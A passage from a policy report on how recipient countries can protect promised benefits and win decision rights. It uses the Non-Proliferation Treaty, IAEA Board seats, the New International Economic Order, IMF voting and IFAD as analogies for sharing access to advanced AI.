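Grossman and Hart are mainly concerned with how this affects earlier decisions. Suppose the ministry could use the new system only if it had already spent 30 on training its staff. It would spend 30 to gain 40, but without control it would gain only 20, so it doesn't train anyone and both sides lose a worthwhile deal. For the same reason, a country might hesitate to build schools or hospitals around an AI service that a foreign company controls, even if the company has behaved well so far.

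Giving the ministry control also has a drawback, because a developer that expects to hand over every improvement at cost has less reason to make any. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should have control when having it improves that side's work more than losing it harms the other's. This favours giving recipients a say over prices, notice periods and the replacement of systems they already depend on, but it doesn't by itself support giving them a vote on everything the developer does.

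Their theory is about firms whose agreements a court will enforce. A poor country in dispute with a foreign developer may have no court that can enforce their agreement, and the developer's own government can change the law. Even a perfectly drafted right to decide may therefore be no more enforceable than a promise of benefits.

### Rights to decide can also be taken away

Acemoglu and Robinson's result depends on the assumption that an elite can't take the vote back. They argue that excluding people again is difficult once they can vote and have formed parties, but their own account of France shows that it can happen. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848. New restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

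A vote is more credible than a promised payment only if it is harder to withdraw. National voters can defend their vote through parties, newspapers and mass protests in the capital. A foreign government with a seat on an AI developer's board has none of these, and if the data centre is in the developer's country, the developer can ignore the board. The seat would give more protection if the developer physically could not operate without the other members' approval, for instance because some of the chips were on their territory.

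Since decision rights are not automatically secure, it makes sense to compare them with other ways of protecting a benefit.

**Money in escrow.** The holder could place a deposit with a third party, to go to the recipients if it stops paying. In the game, suppose the holder keeps the interest for as long as it pays. The deposit then raises the most it will pay by a tenth of the deposit's value. After c has fallen to 20, securing payments of 50 a year would take a deposit of 320, while handing over the value of all those payments at once would take 500. The holder must not be able to force the third party to return the deposit. A deposit also protects money better than it protects access, since a hospital that loses its AI system can't use the money itself to diagnose patients.

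If recipients own part of an AI company, they no longer depend on its generosity for a share of the profits. They still depend on the board to declare a dividend, and the board might instead reinvest the profits or move the most valuable work into another company. Voting shares give some protection, though a small minority can still lose every vote. A company's unilateral pledge about its profits is weaker than either kind of share because the company can drop it, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' returns.

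Open weights protect a country's present benefit very well, because the country keeps its copy of the model. They do little for its future benefit, because the model will become outdated and the next one may be closed. The country also needs its own compute, or it will depend on a cloud provider instead of the developer. Open weights also carry a risk, because the developer can't take the model back from anyone, including dangerous users.

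A treaty makes a broken promise public and can set penalties in advance, such as sanctions. It can also bind future governments. But other states have to be willing to impose the penalties, which is doubtful if they depend on the same AI. A treaty is also an incomplete contract, so someone still has to decide how it applies to AI systems its drafters did not foresee.

A country that supplies something the developer can't easily replace, such as specialised chips or their components, doesn't have to rely on a court or on good will to get the benefits it was promised. It can cut off the supply if the developer breaks the promise, so the developer would lose a lot by doing so. However, few countries are in this position, and using the threat gives the developer a reason to find another supplier.

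Only a right to decide lets recipients respond to situations that nobody foresaw. The other safeguards are mostly better at deterring the giver from withdrawing benefits, or at ensuring that the giver can't take something back. A country that wanted lasting access to AI would do well to ask for both a right to decide and another safeguard. For example, it could ask for a vote on the terms of a service and a deposit that it would receive if the provider ignored the vote.

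All of these measures may fail against a developer with overwhelming power. Justen warned that very advanced AI could give its developer enough of an advantage to break any commitment without being penalized. In the game, c would fall to zero. The developer could ignore sanctions, and could ignore the recipients' votes as easily as a treaty. It might also be able to take back the deposit and the shares by force.

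That possibility makes the choice and timing of shared decisions more important. Recipients could not enforce a right to vote on a developer's profits once the developer was all-powerful. They would have more leverage if they could object before it trained the system that would give it that power, while it still needed other countries' chips, markets or consent and had something to lose by refusing to stop.

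## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: peaceful technology in return for restraint

Countries without nuclear weapons once had bargaining power because some of them could have built their own. In 1968 they began signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the countries that already had the weapons promised to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It is old enough that we can judge how well each side has kept its promises.

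### The bargain, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so by then, so no other country can qualify.

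Under Articles I and II, the five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them, and the other members promise not to make or accept them. Article III requires those other members to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, meaning inspections and record-keeping, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The safeguards are meant to catch anyone who diverts uranium or plutonium from a power station to a bomb. They give every member a check on the countries without weapons, but the treaty does not require the five to accept them.

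Under Article IV, which covers the sharing of benefits, all members have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others should do so, particularly in developing areas. But the article sets no amounts, prices or deadlines, so the suppliers kept what Grossman and Hart call the residual rights. If a country that wants a reactor cites its right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, a supplier that doesn't want to sell can reply that this sale isn't possible.

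Article V contains a more exact promise. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The nuclear states promised to provide this service at a low price that excluded research costs. Other countries could obtain it through an international body on which they had "adequate representation", which would have given them both the benefit and a say in how it was distributed. But governments lost interest in peaceful explosions, and nobody set up the service.

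Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This is the closest the treaty comes to sharing decisions about the weapons themselves, but it gives countries without nuclear weapons little say. The article sets no date for disarmament, and those countries have no right to attend the talks, inspect the arsenals or stop a new missile.

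Members do vote on amendments to the treaty. An amendment needs a majority, now 96 of the 191 members, that includes all five nuclear states and every member on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. France alone could therefore block a change that every other country wanted. So could Togo for now, because it is one of the eleven countries that joined the 35-member Board for 2025–2027 (IAEA, 2025).

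Article X gave the members one stronger vote. Twenty-five years after the treaty came into force, a simple majority would decide whether it continued indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and the five nuclear-weapon states could not veto the decision.

### Seats on the Board

The IAEA opened in 1957, before the treaty existed, to spread peaceful nuclear technology and make sure that its help didn't serve military purposes. All its members meet once a year in a General Conference, but the Board runs the agency between meetings and handles suspected violations.

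The IAEA Statute creates two kinds of Board seat. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member of each region not represented among the ten. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and they can't be re-elected for the next term.

Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority, or 18 votes if every member votes. The elected members could outvote the designated ones if they voted together. But European countries fill seven of the elected seats, which leaves 15 for Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. These regions need the votes of at least three designated members to pass a decision. They can get these votes because the designated members include developing countries such as India, but the same few countries fill those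 seats year after year.

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument about these seats through the agency's archives. The argument began before the agency existed. At the drafting talks in 1956, India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. The Philippines proposed replacing three designated seats with elected ones. Countries that had helped write the draft were reluctant to reopen it.

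In 1961 the General Conference approved extra seats to guarantee representation for Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, but at the same session it again elected no African country. As a remedy, the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend its meetings, where they could speak before each decision but not vote. This counts as voice, but a few members objected that it was "second-class membership".

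By 1977, Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15 per cent of the seats on its Board. The United States argued that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography. Bangladesh's delegate replied that the Americans had found "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution which relied on abundance of technical knowledge". Niger's delegate pointed out that Africa and the Middle East included the principal producers of uranium, and thought it absurd that they lacked the means to make themselves heard.

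The most recent attempt at reform was in 1999, when the General Conference approved a Board of 43 members. The change takes effect only once two-thirds of the agency's members accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. At roughly the recent pace of two acceptances a year, reaching 120 would take another 26 years, and any new members would raise the number required.

Rich countries are only partly to blame, because the reform also requires a list that places every member in a region, and Arab governments objected to having Israel in theirs. Mayhew counts 12 countries that belong to no region and so can't sit on the Board. The reform would also add five designated seats but only three elected ones, so it would do little to shift power towards elected members.

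Even a larger share of the Board would give developing countries power over only part of the bargain. The Board can find that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, report it to the UN Security Council, and suspend the agency's assistance. Those powers matter a great deal to Iran, but they don't extend to the American or Russian arsenals, because Article III doesn't cover those arsenals. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states are also the Security Council's five permanent members, so each can veto any attempt by the Council to punish it or an ally.

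### The suppliers' rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for selling nuclear equipment and material. The group makes decisions by consensus and is not part of the treaty. Some developing countries have since joined, including Brazil and South Africa, but most developing countries are only customers.

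There is a good case for such a group. Refusing a risky sale works only if exporters coordinate, because otherwise a competitor may make the sale. The treaty already forbids members to supply nuclear material without safeguards, and somebody has to decide which pumps, valves and centrifuges are dangerous. But this arrangement lets the sellers interpret a promise they made to the buyers.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has objected to this for decades. In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the movement describes peaceful technology as part of the "grand bargain" behind the treaty and complains of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". In another statement, it argues that once a country has accepted full safeguards, any limit on transfers to it is inconsistent with the treaty.

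Much of the dispute is about the fuel cycle, which covers turning uranium into reactor fuel and handling it after use. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can, with more time, enrich it for a bomb. The Movement claims a sovereign right to the whole cycle. Suppliers reply that a country with its own enrichment plant could leave the treaty and have a weapon soon afterwards. Both sides have their facts right, but the treaty has no rule for choosing between their concerns, so the owners of the technology have made the choice.

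The agency's own assistance causes less conflict. Much of it goes to medicine, farming and water. In 2024 the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western governments, said 146 countries had taken part, including 35 of the least developed. The money comes largely from voluntary contributions, however, and some approved projects never get any. Lawal (2026), in *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*, called for the agency to carry out these unfunded projects "as a matter of equity and treaty obligation". But the treaty does not oblige any particular donor to pay any particular sum, so the benefit can be revoked.

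### The vote of 1995

In 1995 the members had their one chance to vote on the treaty's future. The nuclear states wanted it to last for ever, and for once they needed the other members' support. The others could have offered a series of fixed-term extensions instead, each depending on progress towards disarmament.

On 11 May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, as the nuclear states wanted, without a formal vote and as part of a package. According to the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), essential parts of the package were a stronger process for reviewing the treaty and a resolution calling for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The package also contained principles on disarmament, which included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

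Later events were close to what the model of repeated payments in the previous section predicts. Once the treaty was permanent, the nuclear states had less need of the others' cooperation and less reason to keep offering benefits in return. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. The Middle East zone still doesn't exist, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal to hold a conference about it.

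The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. It's hard to credit the 1995 package with this decline, because the decline began earlier and Washington and Moscow agreed the main cuts between themselves. The last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

The other members could probably have got a little more by holding out. A vote for fixed terms would have given them another occasion to bargain. But their threat to let the treaty lapse wasn't very credible, because they would have suffered badly from a lapse. A country without nuclear weapons has good reason to want its neighbours to stay without them too.

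### India stays out

India never signed the treaty. Its governments called it discriminatory because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they had tested them early, while forbidding all others to have them. This objection also suited India's interests. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. Any Indian government, whatever its views on equality, would have found it hard to accept a treaty that allowed China nuclear weapons but denied them to India.

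Because India refused to join the treaty, it lost access to most of the world's nuclear trade for over thirty years. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let its members sell India reactors and fuel for civilian use. India still had not joined the treaty, had nuclear weapons and opened only some of its facilities to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected at first but eventually agreed to the exception.

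The exemption was hard to reconcile with a principle in the package members had agreed in 1995, that new nuclear supplies to a country without recognised nuclear status should depend on full safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. A group reaffirmed this principle in the United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference. The Non-Aligned Movement still demands a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards.

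India had obtained much of the benefit promised in Article IV without accepting the restraint required by Article II. It could do so because it was a large market and a useful partner against China, advantages that Togo or Bolivia couldn't match. Supporters of the exemption argued, correctly, that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection than isolation had. But the outcome was discouraging for countries that had joined the treaty and obeyed it. India had refused to join, yet it kept its weapons and eventually got the trade as well. It also has a designated seat on the IAEA's Board, where it votes on whether treaty members have kept to their safeguards.

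### A treaty without the nuclear states

In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every country that joins. No nuclear-armed state took part. The countries that adopted the treaty had waited decades for the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate disarmament under Article VI, and they used the United Nations' one-country-one-vote procedures to write a treaty without them.

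The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force on 22 January 2021. In *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*, Ibrahim (2026) called its adoption historic and said that it strengthened the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement as a whole only "took note" of the newer treaty, more cautious wording that reflects differences among its members.

None of this has removed a warhead, because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and no nuclear-armed country has joined. Supporters hope the treaty will work slowly by making the weapons shameful to own and difficult to finance, and they may be right. But the 122 countries that voted for it could decide only what the text said, not what happened to the arsenals. Weaker countries may gain less from an equal vote in a body that powerful countries can ignore than from a hard-won veto in one that powerful countries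 need.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says the fourth conference failed because members disagreed about disarmament. The eleventh met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

The immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 review conference was a dispute between the United States and Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the Americans insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam,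 didn't put the text forward because there was no consensus.

Since the conference works by consensus, any of the 191 members can block its final document. This gives them equal power, but only over the document. Iran could use its veto to keep out a paragraph about itself, but not to obtain a paragraph about American disarmament or to make the United States disarm.

The text was already weak on that subject. According to the United Nations account, between the first draft and the last it lost language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of countries that are expanding and modernising their arsenals, a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments, though they disagreed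 about much else. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war and these states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

The other members did win some points. The Americans tried to delete a passage urging the nuclear states to ratify the test ban, but the other members kept it in. The final draft would also have scheduled face-to-face discussions in 2031 of the nuclear states' reports on their own arsenals. Such discussions are near the bottom of the scale of decision rights, and the members lost them when the document failed.

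After the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that all members felt "everyone's perspectives were heard and respected". If so, Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment suggests they would have considered the procedure fair. But many delegations didn't sound satisfied. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa, Ireland and New Zealand) said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear states, given how much the others had shown.

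South Africa (2026) made the complaint most directly when it told the conference that the treaty cannot succeed if it serves "the security interests of a few rather than all". It described disarmament as the only part of the treaty without substantive progress in fifty years. That overlooks the fall in stockpiles, but South Africa has some standing to complain because it built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

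Developing countries made this complaint while still demanding benefits. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement asked for fewer export restrictions and more money for technical cooperation, and said that the spread of small modular reactors should not create new conditions for access. They also said that non-proliferation draws its legitimacy from disarmament. In their view, neither the access to technology nor the disarmament they had been promised had been delivered in full.

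### Did the assistance buy restraint?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely than others to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if sharing peaceful technology encouraged restraint. The study used more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000.

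He argues that civilian help gives a country engineers, materials and experience, so a bomb looks cheaper and more achievable in a crisis. India's 1974 nuclear test fits this explanation well.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation since 1972. They found that countries receiving help related to the fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is more awkward for the treaty because the IAEA both provides the help and checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The finding doesn't count against the agency's work on cancer treatment or crops.

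The wish for weapons could explain the assistance, rather than the other way around, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training. Researchers can control for a country's wealth and enemies, but they can't observe a secret intention, so they can't fully rule this out.

Assistance can also greatly increase the risk of a weapons programme while leaving that risk small. Suppose that 1 in 200 countries would start a weapons programme in a given year, and that assistance doubles this to 1 in 100. Then 99 out of 100 recipients would still not start one that year. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that energy programmes make a secret weapons effort easier to detect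 and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

Miller's study covered energy programmes and the other two covered assistance, so his result doesn't refute theirs. Together, the three studies give little support to the idea that technology makes governments content to go without weapons. The inspection and dependence that come with the technology may be what restrains them.

The treaty's broader record looks much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them: the five the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. But the treaty isn't the only reason the number stayed low. American alliances protected Japan and West Germany, so they didn't need their own bombs, and American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.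 Many other members had no plans to build a bomb because they lacked the money, the skills or a serious enough threat, so they could accept aid under the treaty without changing their plans.

### What carries over to AI

Almost every country has joined the treaty and almost none has left. The security that members gain from each other's restraint explains why they stay better than technical aid does. Members received reactors and training, but for many the larger gain was that their neighbours also gave up nuclear weapons, and inspectors checked. No supplier can withdraw this gain as it can withdraw a reactor contract, because it comes from everyone's restraint. Near-universal membership therefore doesn't show that technical benefits replaced a say in decisions.

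Countries that accepted the aid kept demanding Board seats, fairer export rules and disarmament for more than half a century. The delegates of 1956 would have recognized Wagner's objection to being a mere user.

Some proposals for AI borrow the treaty's exchange of technology for safety rules, but they would have to deal with a difference in bargaining power. Several countries that signed in the 1960s and 1970s could have built a bomb within a few years, so other countries had reason to offer them something in return for restraint. Few countries today could build a frontier AI system, and promising not to build one gives the rest little bargaining power. Most would have to offer access to their markets or minerals instead.

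Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A hospital's radiation machine can't be turned into a nuclear weapon, and inspectors can weigh uranium. But the same general-purpose model that helps a doctor may help someone attack a computer network, and anyone who obtains its trained parameters can copy them at almost no cost. Compute is more like nuclear material, since data centres are large and the most advanced chips come from few suppliers, but inspectors who count chips still have to find out what they are used for. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion to show which countries or companies had acquired a dangerous capability by a given date.

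The 1995 vote is easier to apply to AI. Countries that accept limits on AI in return for access could insist that the arrangement be renewed every few years by majority vote, with no veto for the leading states. Their threat not to renew it would have to be more credible than the non-nuclear states' threat was in 1995.

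## The New International Economic Order: demands for votes, answered with aid

In the 1970s developing countries asked for a new bargain covering most of the world economy. On 1 May 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* without a vote, along with a *Programme of Action*. In December it added a *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*, which President Luis Echeverría of Mexico had proposed two years earlier. Developing countries wanted better prices for their raw materials, access to technology, and control over their own resources and the foreign companies that worked them. They also wanted more say in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, and in the World Bank, which lends for development.

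The Group of 77, a coalition of most of the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, led the campaign, as Nils Gilman recounts in *The NIEO as Usable Past*. In *The New International Economic Order*, he says the campaign aimed to change how the world economy was governed so that developing countries got more of the gains. On his account, votes were partly a means of getting benefits. If so, a large enough offer of benefits might have satisfied some of the campaigners.

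Developing countries made their demands at a good moment. In October 1973 the oil exporters had sharply raised the price of oil. Ozay Mehmet calls this the first time that producers of a raw material had acted together to set the terms of trade in a strategic commodity worldwide. Rich countries feared that exporters of other raw materials would do the same.

### Resources and authority

Most of the Programme of Action is about resources. It links the prices of poor countries' exports to the prices of their imports, and provides for buffer stocks, which buy a commodity when it is cheap and sell it when it is scarce. It also rules out investment in new factories for synthetic materials where natural ones would do. Rich countries were to consider returning the customs duties they collected on poor countries' goods. They were also to meet, and if possible exceed, the aid target they had already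 accepted.

The demands for authority were of two kinds, and one was for authority at home. Under the Charter, a state may nationalise foreign property, and its own courts settle any dispute about compensation. This would protect a country against a mining company on its territory but give the country no part in decisions made in Washington or London.

The other demand was for a part in those decisions. In the Declaration, UN members called for the "active, full and equal participation" of developing countries in all decisions that concern the international community, which comes close to Goodin's all-affected principle. In the Programme of Action, they were more specific, asking for a "more equitable pattern of voting rights" at the World Bank and for developing countries to take part effectively, "whether recipients or contributors". By including recipients, they rejected the usual argument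 for weighted voting, that whoever puts in the money should decide how to use it.

Article 10 of the Charter joins the two kinds of demand by giving all states a right to take part fully in solving world economic problems and to share equitably in the benefits. But states are to take part through international organisations "in accordance with their existing and evolving rules", and the IMF's existing rules gave most of the votes to rich countries.

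Rich countries did not contest Article 10. A committee report to the UN General Assembly lists eighteen amendments that various groups of them proposed, and none would have changed that article. They wanted to delete the right to form producers' associations, the article on preferential treatment and the article on export prices, and to replace "shall" with "should" in the opening principles. They probably left Article 10 alone because its wording allowed a country to accept it and keep every vote it had.

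### A majority of 120

On 12 December 1974 the Assembly adopted the Charter by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The record of the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974) shows that the United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against. France, Italy, Japan and Canada were among the abstainers. The Soviet bloc, China and a few rich countries, including Sweden and Australia, voted in favour.

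The sixteen countries that did not support the Charter included all seven that would soon form the G7, the group of leading industrial democracies. They cast 12 per cent of the Assembly's votes on the Charter but held more than half of the votes in the IMF. The majority could therefore pass a text about the IMF without being able to change the institution. China's delegate warned that the Charter would still be "only a text on paper" after the Assembly adopted it.

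Canada's delegate said his government supported the aim of a fairer distribution of wealth but could not accept the article on nationalisation. The article did not mention international law, and Canada thought it allowed a state to confiscate property. Some supporters also had doubts. Thailand voted for the whole text but pointed out that it had promised, in its own investment law, never to nationalise certain foreign companies.

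Article 3 of the Charter requires countries that share a natural resource, such as a river, to inform and consult one another before exploiting it. Argentina, which lies downstream of Brazil on the Paraná, had proposed it. Brazil voted for the Charter but against the article, arguing that a duty to consult could let a neighbour delay or even veto a project on Brazilian soil. Its delegate said that giving international bodies power over a state's development projects "would be an abuse of power". The article passed by 100 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

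Brazil's worry was reasonable, since the article did not define a shared resource or set a time limit for consultation. But the United States could have used the same reasoning against giving Brazil more say over the IMF. Governments that want a say in decisions abroad are often reluctant to give foreigners a say in decisions at home, but a principle that everyone affected should be heard would apply to both kinds of decision.

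### What the rich countries granted

Rich countries answered mainly with aid and trade preferences. Under a preference scheme, a rich country charges lower tariffs on goods from developing countries without asking for the same in return. The European Community already had such a scheme. In 1975 it also signed the Lomé Convention, which gave 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries aid, easier access to its market and some compensation when their export earnings fell.

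The American scheme of tariff preferences began in 1976. Congress left out many of the goods that poor countries were best placed to sell, including most textiles and shoes. It also excluded members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, so a country could lose the preferences by using the kind of bargaining power that had helped to win them. Congress could withdraw the preferences, and the countries that built factories around them had no vote on whether they continued. It let the scheme lapse at the end of 2020.

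Rich countries promised aid worth 0.7 per cent of their national income, but most have never reached that target. The Programme of Action could not set a penalty for missing it, because the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations.

The plan for commodity prices shrank. Governments agreed in 1980 to set up a Common Fund for Commodities, partly to finance buffer stocks, and the preamble to the *Agreement establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* still gives a new international economic order as its purpose. The agreement came into force only in 1989, after several of the commodity agreements it was meant to support had failed. In draft amendments to that agreement, the Common Fund for Commodities (2026) describes itself as a "development partner" to other organisations. It finances projects that may well help farmers, but it does not set commodity prices.

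### Votes in the IMF

A member's votes in the IMF depend mainly on its quota, the sum it pays in, which broadly reflects the size of its economy. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. These made up about 11 per cent of the total when the Fund began, but fell to about 2 per cent by the mid-2000s because quotas grew and basic votes did not. A reform that took effect in 2011 raised the share to 5.5 per cent.

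The largest change in IMF voting power in the 1970s favoured countries with money. In 1975 members agreed to double the oil exporters' share of the quotas, from about 5 to 10 per cent, without reducing the other developing countries' share. Saudi Arabia, which could now lend the Fund large sums, gained votes, while countries that could only borrow kept roughly the share they had. The IMF also set up a committee of finance ministers in which developing countries were represented, but it could only advise.

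Amending the IMF's founding articles had required four-fifths of the votes, so the United States, with about a fifth, could block any amendment. As the American share declined, members raised the threshold to 85 per cent, with effect from 1978. The United States gave up some of its votes but kept its veto, because any share over 15 per cent was now enough to block an amendment.

The United States now holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Changing the quotas, which largely determine how votes are distributed, requires 85 per cent. All the other members together have only 83.5 per cent, so countries with few votes need American consent to get more. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14 per cent, just short of a veto. Most ordinary decisions, including loans, need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States can't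 veto them.

In November 2024 the IMF added a 25th seat to its Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, and gave it to sub-Saharan Africa. The seat gave the region a third director but no additional votes, because directors cast only the votes of the countries that elect them.

The extra seat still has some value, because the Board usually seeks consensus and seldom counts votes, and two directors had been speaking for more than forty countries. A third director has more time to learn what each country needs and may persuade colleagues. The seat gives African governments more voice but doesn't help them outvote anyone. A year earlier, IMF governors had approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas and allocated it in proportion to existing quotas so that shares would hardly change.

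### Why the campaign lost force

*The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization* calls the campaign a failure as a political programme and says most of its proposals never came close to taking effect. Svetličič (2022) writes in *Lessons of the New International Economic Order for the Contemporary World Economy* that most assessments call it a failure, though he thinks its ideas are still relevant. There is less agreement about why it failed.

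One explanation is that the coalition was divided. The higher oil price had given it bargaining power, but as *The New International Economic Order* (Africa Portal, 2023) notes, the increase hurt every country that imported oil, many of them poor. The Programme of Action dealt with this awkwardly. One section called the exporters' action "legitimate and perfectly justified", and another set up emergency help for countries struggling to pay for food, fertiliser and energy. Nicholls's doctoral thesis on the campaign (2019) describes conflicts within the Group of 77 at the special session where the Assembly adopted these texts.

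The division mattered because only the oil exporters could make a serious threat, and their interests were partly separate from those of other developing countries. Once they had higher prices and more votes in the IMF, they had little reason to risk an embargo to get votes for Bangladesh. Producers of copper and bauxite tried to follow OPEC's example but had much less success, since buyers could find other suppliers or use other materials. In terms of the repeated game earlier in this report, rich countries had overestimated c, the value of the others' cooperation, and offered less as they lowered their estimate.

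Others blame the debt crisis. Many developing countries had borrowed from Western banks at variable rates, and when the US central bank raised interest rates sharply from 1979, their repayments rose while export prices fell. In August 1982 Mexico, whose president had proposed the Charter, announced that it could not pay. Indebted governments then went one at a time to the IMF, which set conditions on its loans, and they were no longer in a position to make demands about how it was run.

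According to a 2024 IPS News commentary, the causation ran the other way, and poor countries had to borrow from commercial lenders because rich countries had neither provided the aid they promised nor reformed the IMF. This can be only part of the explanation, because some of the largest debtors were middle-income countries that banks were eager to lend to, and they might have borrowed heavily anyway. Either way, the debt crisis came too late to explain the outcome on voting, because members had settled the IMF's new thresholds and quotas before 1979.

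Rich countries' opposition fits the dates better. *An excerpt from The world needs a new socialist development theory*, by csloh, argues that they created the G7 in 1975 to push back against the new order. The leaders who first met that year also had a recession and unstable exchange rates to discuss, but they did coordinate their answer to the developing countries. They also made concessions. In September 1975 the Assembly passed a milder resolution, *Development and international economic co-operation* (1975), after the United States had offered more finance for countries whose export earnings fell. The American delegation accepted the resolution but did not accept that a new economic order existed.

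Some of the proposals would have been hard to carry out even with goodwill. A buffer stock that holds a price above the market level encourages producers to grow or mine more, and eventually runs out of money to buy the surplus. This happened in 1985 to the International Tin Council, which had both producers and consumers as members. But the problems with buffer stocks were not a reason to deny African countries more votes at the IMF.

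The best explanation for why the voting rules barely changed is that rich countries opposed changing them, and the rules could not be changed without their consent. Rich countries came under little pressure to consent because developing countries were divided and in debt.

### Equal thirds at the agricultural fund

Developing countries obtained both money and votes in one institution, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), which finances farming projects in poor rural areas. Governments adopted its founding agreement in June 1976, while the oil exporters were still rich enough to have influence, and the agreement came into force in November 1977.

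The agreement divided members into rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries, and gave each category 600 of the 1,800 votes. Rich countries and oil exporters provided nearly all of the money, and the other developing countries received most of it. Any two categories voting together could outvote the third by two to one. The oil exporters could therefore join the other developing countries to outvote the rich countries, or join the rich countries to outvote the recipients.

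Any category could also prevent the governing council from making a decision by staying away, because a meeting needed governors with half of the votes in each category to be present. The Dutch treaty series, *Tractatenblad*, prints this earlier wording alongside the later text.

This arrangement depended on the oil exporters continuing to pay. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, the exporters' contributions dwindled, and rich countries objected to providing a growing share of the money while holding a fixed third of the votes. In 1995 members agreed to replace the categories. They kept the original 1,800 votes and added new ones with each round of contributions. IFAD's page on *Voting Rights* gives the rate as 100 new votes for every $158 million contributed.

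Members receive some of these votes equally and others according to what they have paid. The 1995 design reserves a third of the total, as equal membership votes, for the countries in the old third category, which can earn more by contributing. Recipients therefore kept a guaranteed minority of the votes, but developing countries as a whole lost the fixed two-thirds they had formally held. The fund has survived, and the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the International Fund for Agricultural Development* (1976) now has 180 parties.

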